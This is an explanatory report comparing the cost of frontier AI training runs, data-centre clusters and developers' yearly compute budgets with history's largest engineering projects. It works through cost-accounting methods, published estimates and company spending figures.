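# The cost of frontier AI training compared with history's largest engineering projects

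## What is being compared, and in which units

Companies train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, by running one very large computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The cost of that computation has grown several-fold a year, and the chips, buildings and power equipment behind it now cost as much as great public projects typically once did. Journalists, investors and researchers therefore often compare AI with history's largest engineering projects: particle accelerators, the experimental fusion reactor ITER in southern France, the James Webb Space Telescope, national nuclear power programmes, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon landings.

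Spending on each of those efforts grew fast and then stopped growing. If it tended to stop at a similar scale, that scale might give a rough idea of where AI spending will slow. But costs for both AI and the earlier projects are given in several units, and comparing figures in mismatched units can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

### A training run and its three prices

A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the parameters step by step. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. Runs last weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, so a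 developer who wants a much larger run needs more chips or better ones.

Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of chips, servers and networking equipment and at once trains a model on them for 100 days. The purchase cost is $1 billion. Yet the hardware still works on day 101, and the developer can train other models on it, serve customers with it or sell it. The amortised cost charges the model only for the value that the hardware lost during the run, plus the energy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, tie that loss to price-performance, which is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. Chips lose value mainly because newer chips do more per dollar, and at the rate Cottier and colleagues use, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Their formula comes to roughly this:

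amortised hardware cost ≈ value at the start of the run × length of the run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate equivalent to a 28% loss over a year. For the invented cluster, the result is about $88 million before energy, less than a tenth of the purchase cost. The gap can be wider for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had an amortised cost of $40 million, while buying the hardware cost $800 million.

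The amortised figure suits questions about the economics of making and selling models over the life of the hardware, while the purchase cost shows how much capital somebody has to raise and put at risk. A collider has no comparable resale market, so its price is better compared with a purchase cost. Amortisation also assumes that someone will still want the chips after the run. If demand for AI collapsed, the value of the chips would collapse too, and the amortised figure would have been too low.

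A developer's yearly compute bill covers much more than the final run, the one that yields the released model. Research compute spending also covers experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run, which implies a larger share for the final run. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Wu divide by everything a firm spends on research compute in a period. They also count dollars rather than computation, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP because experiments tend to leave chips idle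 more often than final runs do.

The yearly bill also includes inference, the computation that answers users' requests. Inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A compute bill excludes salaries, which is a large omission when comparing it with a public project's total that includes labour. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

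### Run, cluster, company, sector

The amortised cost of a training run is a charge for using a machine that already exists. The natural comparison is with the cost of a season of measurements at a collider or a share of a telescope's observing time. Comparing it with the cost of building the collider makes AI look far cheaper than it is.

A cluster is a large set of AI chips networked to work on one job, usually in one data centre. The leading ones hold more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The purchase cost of a cluster can fairly be compared with the construction cost of a single large machine, such as a collider, ITER, the Webb telescope or one nuclear power station. This comparison would have been strange ten years ago, because AI training depends on heavy construction only at very large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down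 due to increasing lead times*, a laboratory investing less than about $30 million in compute can rent chips, and one investing up to about $1 billion can buy them within months, but an investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires building a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years. The owner of a cluster can still switch it to another job or another customer, which isn't possible with a collider tunnel.

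A company's yearly compute bill should be compared with the yearly budget of an agency or programme, such as NASA's in one year of the 1960s. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so Epoch AI treats OpenAI's 2024 bill as a cloud expense, separate from the upfront cost of the data centres. The cloud company records the chips as capital expenditure (a year's spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment), and the AI developer records the rent for them as an expense, so adding the two counts the hardware twice.

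The sector is all the large companies taken together, and its counterpart is a build-out, a programme of many similar installations such as France's fleet of reactors or the fibre-optic cable laid in the late 1990s. At this level, *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) compares the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies with the telecom and housing booms. What counts as the sector's spending is a matter of choice. Company totals include data centres abroad and spending unrelated to AI, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for the United States adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and only the computer spending above its earlier trend.

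Public debate often compares AI spending with engineering projects of a different scope. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compares a decade of spending by a whole industry with single programmes that each had one goal. Even if the arithmetic is right, it does not show that any one AI project is larger than Apollo. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) has the opposite problem, because its AI figure is the projected rental price of a single run. It compares that price with three different kinds of spending: a $3.5 billion laser-fusion laboratory, the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson and one year of Apollo's budget.

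### One project, twelve prices

After choosing the right level, we still have to make several accounting decisions, which can matter a great deal. In an invented example, a government once spent $10 billion over ten years to build a large scientific machine. Annual spending averaged $1 billion, starting low, peaking at $2 billion in the fifth year and then tailing off. The machine then ran for twenty years at $0.5 billion a year, for another $10 billion in total. For simplicity, prices and output stayed constant while the project lasted. Since then, prices have risen fourfold and real output threefold, so nominal national income has grown twelvefold, from $2.5 trillion to $30 trillion.

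| Spending counted | Money of the day | Today's prices | Same share of today's national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building year | $1 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Peak year | $2 billion | $8 billion | $24 billion |
| All construction | $10 billion | $40 billion | $120 billion |
| Construction and operation | $20 billion | $80 billion | $240 billion |

Suppose a company buys a $30 billion cluster in a single year. Whether AI has overtaken the machine depends on whether the cluster is compared with the machine's peak year of spending or its total construction cost. In today's prices, the cluster cost nearly four times as much as the peak year but only three quarters of the total. As a share of national income, it cost 25% more than the peak year but only a quarter of the total.

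Projects can rank differently by total cost than by peak-year share, which is a project's spending in its costliest year divided by gross domestic product (GDP, the usual measure of national income) in that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the two famous projects with US energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Energy research cost the most in total, at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, against $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. But that spending was spread over 35 years, and its peak-year share was only 0.1%, compared with 0.4% for each of the other two. Peak-year share measures the burden on a country's economy when spending was heaviest, which matters for AI because the money is spent quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that even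 the largest data centres can be built in about two years, much less time than a machine that takes a decade.

Lifetime cost includes more than construction and electricity. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, defines life-cycle cost in *Types of Cost Estimates* as the cost of everything needed to develop, produce, operate, maintain and dispose of a system. Published prices often cover much less, and even "construction" has no fixed meaning. *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (2014) describes two conventions among accelerator builders. "European accounting" covers the industrial contracts for the major items and the associated labour. "US accounting" adds research and development, engineering design, management, overheads, expected price rises and a reserve for unexpected costs, which makes the total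 2.0 to 2.5 times as high. If the invented machine's $10 billion price follows European accounting, the same machine would be priced at $20 billion to $25 billion under US accounting. Some estimates fall between the two conventions. *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders* (Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) applied a common cost model to many proposed colliders but left out both the reserve and future price rises.

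Converting historical costs to today's prices is routine and indispensable. GAO's *Inflation Adjustments* explains how to restate every year's spending in the dollars of one base year, so that general inflation is not mistaken for growth in cost. This conversion does not account for growth in the economy itself. The Empire State Building, an example in Officer and Williamson's *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, cost $41 million in 1931. Adjusted for prices, that was $507 million in 2011 dollars. As an equal share of GDP, it was about $8.1 billion, sixteen times as much. The price-adjusted figure is useful for estimating what comparable materials and labour would cost. MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* recommends the share of GDP for measuring a project's importance in its own day, because a poorer economy had less material and labour to spare.

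Shares of GDP can also mislead. Lohn and Musser gave Apollo's yearly cost as 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion in the economy when they wrote, but 2.2% is the Congressional Research Service figure for Apollo's peak share of federal spending. Its share of GDP was 0.4%, so their figure was more than five times too high. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use 0.8% for the peak of the Apollo era because they count all of NASA's spending, including its work outside Apollo. Because several governments pay for ITER, its cost as a share of any one country's GDP means little.

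For single machines, construction cost in today's prices is the most natural measure to compare with the purchase cost of a cluster. For national programmes and build-outs, the peak-year share is better, because the yearly burden stops them more often than the total over decades does.

### What a bend is

On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, steady exponential growth is a straight line. A bend is the point at which a long exponential rise in the size or budget of the largest projects slows markedly or stops. The term applies to a series of projects or to a programme's growth over time. Spending on a single building site falls to zero when construction ends, which does not by itself count as a bend.

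A bend can occur because the funder cancels the project or because the project succeeds. The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support large energy plants that industry would not finance alone, ended in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withheld its support. The Manhattan Project had delivered its bombs by August 1945 and closed the following year. Apollo is harder to classify because its funding peaked in fiscal year 1966, three years before the first landing, when much of the development work still remained.

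Elsewhere the budget levels off, and a laboratory on a flat income can build a larger machine only by spreading the work over more years or giving up something else. Finally, a better method may make size unnecessary. Lohn and Musser point to AlphaFold, an AI system that made great progress in predicting protein structures without record amounts of computation. But a better method does not always reduce spending, because a developer can put the savings into more computation if a larger run still yields a better model.

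These cases are not equally useful as evidence about AI. Cancellations and flat budgets give some evidence of the most that funders will spend. A programme that ended because it reached its goal may have stopped well below that limit, so its peak spending shows only that a country was once willing to spend that much.

The uncertainty over units affects dates less than the table of twelve prices might suggest, because AI costs grow so quickly. If two measures differ by a factor *g* and costs multiply by *r* each year, the gap between them equals ln *g* / ln *r* years of growth. *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a twelvefold gap equals about two years of growth. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware cost of the leading clusters has grown more slowly, 1.9-fold a year since 2019, and at that rate the same gap equals nearly four years. Both figures assume that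 growth continues at its past rate, so neither would hold if the trend bent.

The comparison raises two questions. The first is how soon AI, compared with earlier projects at the same level, will reach the scale at which their growth slowed. Private investors and paying customers finance most of AI, whereas legislatures financed most of the earlier projects, so the second question is whether the source of funding affects the scale at which growth slows.

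## What a frontier training run costs

AI developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so nearly every figure in public debate is an outsider's estimate. Outsiders start from whatever is publicly known, typically the type or number of chips or the length of the run, and estimate the rest from price lists and assumptions.

### From computation to dollars

The basic quantity is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. A run's total chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run in hours. If either figure is unknown, the total can be estimated by dividing the computation the run required by the amount a chip performs in an hour. Chips run well below their rated speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the rated speed they reach is called their utilisation.

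Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilisation:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

On 100,000 chips, the run would last 29 days. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. An error in any input changes this estimate proportionately. At 30% utilisation, for example, the same run costs $185 million.

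Multiplying chip-hours by a rental price is the simplest of the three methods that Cottier and colleagues use. They take the price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested showed that cloud companies will charge well below their list prices. They prefer a different method, amortised cost, which takes more steps. Suppose the chip in the example sells for $20,000. On average, a complete Nvidia server costs 1.64 times as much as its AI chips alone, and the network that joins the servers adds another 23%. That brings the hardware cost to about $40,000 per chip, or about $4 billion for 100,000 chips.

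New hardware worth $40,000 loses about $1.48 of value per hour at the amortisation formula's yearly rate of 0.32, or $103 million over 69 million chip-hours. If the chips had already been on the market for a year when training began, they would have less value left to lose, and the total would drop to about $75 million.

The last cost is energy. Cottier and colleagues multiply the hardware's rated power by the share of it that the hardware draws (75% for Nvidia chips), the chip-hours and the price of electricity. They then add 10% for cooling and power distribution at the largest cloud companies' data centres, or 25% elsewhere. With a rated power of 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the server, a 25% addition and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the example run uses 85 gigawatt-hours, which cost about $7 million. This brings the total to $110 million, compared with $140 million by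 the rental method.

The gap is usually larger for real models. The rental estimates in the study were about twice the amortised ones on average, since a cloud company's hourly price has to cover its buildings, staff and profit. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised figure because most frontier developers own their hardware or have private agreements with a cloud company. For a developer that rents, though, a negotiated rental price is closer to what it actually spends.

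On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Doubling electricity prices would therefore add only about a tenth to the cost of a run. These figures exclude the data-centre building, its maintenance staff and any purchased training data.

The third method covers a model's whole development. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, since it requires knowing who worked on each and for how long. To account for experiments and failed attempts, they multiplied the computation of the final run by a median factor of 2.2. Limited evidence supports this factor. OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 using at least 14% as much computation as the final run, and Meta's researchers put the total cost of their GPT-3 replica, OPT-175B, at roughly twice that of the largest run. To estimate staff costs, the study multiplied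 the number of credited contributors by a guess at the share of their time spent on the model (usually around 20%) and by typical pay at AI companies (a median of $330,000 a year). This is the study's least certain estimate, because outsiders don't know how many of the 941 people Google credited on Gemini, or the 284 OpenAI credited on GPT-4, worked on the model for more than a few days.

### How far off the estimates may be

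Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their amortised estimates for models trained on Nvidia-type chips, so the range for a $100 million estimate is $30 million to $400 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours, which they think they know to within a factor of three, and the price of the chips, which they think they know to within a factor of two.

The range widens to between 0.2 and 5 times for models that Google trained on its own chips, called TPUs. Google rents TPUs but has never sold them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable Nvidia chip was priced at about $12,100. They valued the TPU v4 at the geometric mean of the two, roughly $5,200.

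How fast chips lose value has surprisingly little effect on the estimates. If chips lost 50% of their value each year instead of 28%, the estimates would rise by about 30% on average. Faster depreciation raises the share of the hardware's value that a run uses up, but it also means the hardware was worth less when the run began.

The estimates could be checked against reported spending for only two models. Going by Meta's training log, OPT-175B cost $1.98 million; the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a publicly funded research project, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million; the rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million. The amortised figure was too low both times. This may be weak evidence about today's frontier, since both runs cost less than a hundredth of what the largest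 ones do now, and reported spending of this kind tends to reflect rental prices.

### The record from GPT-3 to Grok 4

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost $4 million over the model's whole development. Dividing by their median factor of 2.2 gives about $2 million for the final run. GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million over its whole development, including the $40 million for the final run in the amortised estimate.

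Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. Epoch based the estimate on what was known about the training of Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since.

| Model | Released | Final run | Range |
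|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about $2 million | $0.6 million to $8 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | $12 million to $160 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | $6 million to $150 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | $150 million to $2 billion |

The ranges use the relative errors from the 2024 study. Applying them to Grok 4 is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because chip-hours are again the least certain input. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's computation at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spread over 246 million chip-hours, that implies a utilisation of about 56% on the chip in the worked example, compared with only 48% for BLOOM. If Grok 4's utilisation was 40%, the run would have needed nearly 350 million chip-hours and cost about $690 million.

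A company's total spending provides a rough check on estimates for individual runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024, roughly a tenth of its $5 billion research compute bill. That sum covers all the models OpenAI trained to completion that year, so a single run could plausibly have cost hundreds of millions of dollars by then, but not several billion.

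As of July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date, and finds that it rose roughly tenfold, after inflation, between GPT-4 and July 2026. Epoch AI's estimates have a serious limitation, because they leave out any developer that discloses neither its chips nor its computation, however much it spent.

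### Three growth rates

Of the three commonly quoted growth rates for training, two measure cost and one measures computation, though people often treat them as competing estimates. The 2024 study found that the cost of a run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI now gives annual growth of 3.5-fold for cost and 5-fold for computation. Over five years, the two cost rates would multiply cost by about 80 and 525, and the third would multiply computation by about 3,100.

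The gap between cost and computation is the easier one to explain. A developer gets more computation by spending more and by getting more computation for each dollar, so

growth of computation ≈ growth of cost × growth of price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the 5-fold estimate, which has a 90% range of 4 to 6. The relation can be far off in any single year because price-performance improves in jumps. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. When price-performance is flat, a developer has to pay nearly five times as much for five times the computation.

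The two cost figures differ partly because they describe different populations. Cottier and colleagues fitted their trend to 41 models of all kinds, each among the ten largest when it appeared, and their data end in 2023. Their sample includes Google's models, for which TPU prices were guessed. Without those models, the rate rises to 3.0-fold, with a range of 2.4 to 3.7, which includes 3.5. The older figures also fit the equation less well. Cottier and colleagues assumed that price-performance improved by 38% a year, and 2.4 × 1.38 gives only 3.3-fold growth in computation. They note that the 38% excludes the one-time gains from switching to less precise arithmetic, which newer chips perform much faster, and this omission explains some of the shortfall.

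The models in the table suggest a rate between the two, at roughly threefold a year. GPT-4 cost about twenty times as much as GPT-3 after just under three years, and Grok 4 cost about twelve times as much as GPT-4 after two years and four months. No costlier run is known since Grok 4. A tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is only a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have taken GPT-4's $40 million to about $2.6 billion. Either costs have stopped growing at the old pace, or outsiders can no longer see the costliest runs.

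### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, the developer Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases considerably less. The figure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. The article also includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote on the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

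At the prices in the worked example, a run under 10²⁶ FLOP costs less than $140 million, and even less on newer chips. Some of the Claude models trained with less than that amount of compute were among the most capable in the world when they were released. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is right, these models cost less than a third as much to train as Grok 4, which was released about a year earlier.

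The threshold comes from California's AI safety law, SB 53, which uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵. This may be why the company gave a ceiling instead of each model's total, though the totals would have been far more useful for estimating costs.

"Most" counts models regardless of their size. Anthropic's latest generation includes, from smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The statement would still be true if the first three were below 10²⁶ FLOP and Fable were far above it. The statement also covers only released models. According to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's in-house capability index, compared with 179.4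 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. The developer therefore does not appear to have kept the total low by counting only pretraining.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about the size of frontier models, replied to that post that the disclosure is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He conceded that he had overestimated the compute for the earlier Opus 4 models. His old guess was 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. His new one is about a quarter as many operations in 16-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of 25,000. Using more bits stores each number more precisely, but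 an H100 performs 16-bit operations only about half as fast as 8-bit ones. A quarter of the operations at half the speed takes half the chip time, so the estimated cost falls only by half.

The same complication affects Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next frontier model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027. Nesov now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. But Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, runs 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, so both versions of the run would take about the same time on the same chips. The run would cost $2.1 billion at the worked example's prices, but $1.1 billion is more likely if price-performance has kept improving at its usual rate since Grok 4.

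Those guesses need wide error margins. Nesov infers the size of Claude models partly from Anthropic's prices and an assumed profit margin, and the Opus revision shows how wrong such inferences can be. The GPT-4 estimate is more reliable because it is based on chip-hours and hardware prices, and Anthropic's statement gives no reason to change it. The statement also doesn't directly concern xAI, OpenAI or Google.

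At Anthropic, at least, the computation in a single training run has probably grown more slowly than the trend of 5-fold growth a year, which weakens the case for extending that trend to every leading developer. Starting from Grok 4, the trend leads to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026 and more than 5 × 10²⁷ by January 2027. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 4% of the July figure, and even Nesov's guess for the postponed run is under a third of the January figure.

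### What better algorithms do to the cost

Anthropic's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Nesov estimates that the methods that became available in 2026 reduce the computation needed by about a factor of three. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov assumes for the sake of argument, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP. At the worked example's prices, the cost would fall from about $420 million to $140 million, even without better chips.

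OpenAI has improved its models considerably while hardly changing the pretrained model underneath. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, as 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, so models with the same pretraining loss can differ in total training cost.

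Kaplan believes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. 自由時報 notes that Anthropic has not published how much each technique contributed. *My picture of the present in AI* offers an outside guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, with larger runs and spending on data accounting for the rest.

The effect on the cost of the largest runs depends on how much improvement developers want. If a developer aims for a tenfold yearly increase in effective computation (the computation performed multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), and algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, the cost of a run must grow 10 ÷ (3 × 1.49), or about 2.2-fold, each year. If algorithms improve sixfold, the cost must grow by only 12% a year. Faster algorithmic progress could therefore nearly halt the growth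 in cost without slowing capabilities, provided that the target stays at tenfold.

Kaplan writes that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

Developers may not settle for that. A rival with the same algorithms and ten times the computation should get a better model, and algorithms spread as researchers publish them or change employers. Many of the best methods also save proportionally more computation in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might save only about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but be equivalent to quadrupling the computation in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that caps the size of its runs gives up some of these savings.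 If Nesov's guess about the January run is roughly right, Anthropic itself plans to use fifteen times the computation that Kaplan thinks might be enough.

Finding better algorithms is itself expensive. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at $140 million would be about 1.4% of that.

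## What AI clusters and yearly compute budgets cost

A training run lasts months at most, but someone has to pay for a whole data center before the run can start. The industry measures these data centers by the electricity they can draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. The largest now approach one gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes use.

### The price of a gigawatt

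Epoch AI has modelled a typical data centre owned by a large US cloud company, with one gigawatt of power for the computing equipment and Nvidia's GB200 servers throughout. It would cost $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its full power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On those assumptions, electricity would cost about $590 million a year, roughly two thirds of the operating budget.

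To combine up-front and yearly costs, Epoch AI converts each purchase into an annual charge. A dollar of servers or network equipment costs 24 cents a year, roughly the payments on a five-year loan at 6% to 7%. A dollar of buildings, which last longer, costs 13 cents a year. The total cost of ownership is $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60% of it, or $5.1 billion. Dividing that $5.1 billion by 0.24 gives a purchase price of about $21 billion for the servers. The same method gives about $24 billion for servers and network together and $14 billion for nearly everything else, mainly the building, its cooling and its power equipment.

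Google reports a similar split. It told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres (quoted in Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

The assumed life of the chips affects the yearly cost of a site more than it affected the cost of a single run, because the owner has to recover the equipment's full price before it becomes worthless. The modelled site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

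Other estimates of the price per gigawatt are closer than they look, because some refer to server power and others to facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The broker Bernstein's breakdown, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, implies a total of a little over $30 billion, with mechanical and electrical systems making up close to a third.

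### Colossus 2 and Hyperion

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, built by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips have the combined peak speed of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. In mid-2024 the leading sites had only about 100,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) put the IT power of Colossus 2, the power available to its computing equipment, at 946 megawatts in September. At the modelled price, the purchase cost is

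0.946 gigawatts × $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ $36 billion

The true figure could be well above or below that. Epoch AI infers the capacity of many sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Where it could check these estimates against other evidence, such as the number of chips, they differed by a factor of 1.5 or less. An error that large would put the cost of Colossus 2 as low as $24 billion or as high as $54 billion. The price per gigawatt is uncertain too. At the older rate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $42 billion. The model also assumes that all the power comes from the grid, so on-site generators would add to the cost. Building quickly might add to it too, since xAI planned to reach a gigawatt of facility power within 12 months of starting construction.

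Meta's Hyperion, under construction in Louisiana, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, it would cost almost $90 billion. But Hyperion's chips will be newer. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, a year and a half of improvement would cut the figure to about $50 billion. That is probably too low, because the cost includes buildings, which don't get cheaper the way chips do.

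Published prices can be much lower. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished facilities. That sum probably excludes most of the chips. At $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing equipment, it would pay for about three gigawatts of buildings.

A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, though the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. These times run from when workers begin clearing the land to when the first gigawatt of facility power is online, which may be long before the campus is complete. Microsoft's Fairwater, for example, was due to open its first phase in March 2026 and its last in September 2027, at a total cost of more than $100 billion.

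### What the developers spend in a year

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You (2026) of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In 2025, it spent about $6.8 billion on compute, out of $9.7 billion in total spending, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026).

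Some of the latest growth reflects higher prices. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, told the US securities regulator in an amended filing that capacity rented for short periods was one of two main causes of its third-quarter operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This capacity is much more expensive than capacity under the company's multi-year contracts, and it cost $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic's computing capacity has therefore probably grown less over the past year than its spending.

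Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, according to the filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These payments stretch over about two decades, so the total isn't comparable to the smaller sum that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on capital expenditure in 2026. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need more than 22 years to spend $895.4 billion.

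If Anthropic keeps renting, hardly any of this will show up as its own capital expenditure. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, when it had already signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct.

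OpenAI's bill is larger but has grown more slowly, roughly tripling each year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

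These figures allow a rough check on the cost model. If OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.2 gigawatts during 2025, it paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for the year, about 50% more than the $8.5 billion it would cost to own a gigawatt of capacity. Part of the difference is presumably the cloud companies' profit. Part may cover the risk that chips become obsolete early, since the modelled yearly cost is also $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years.

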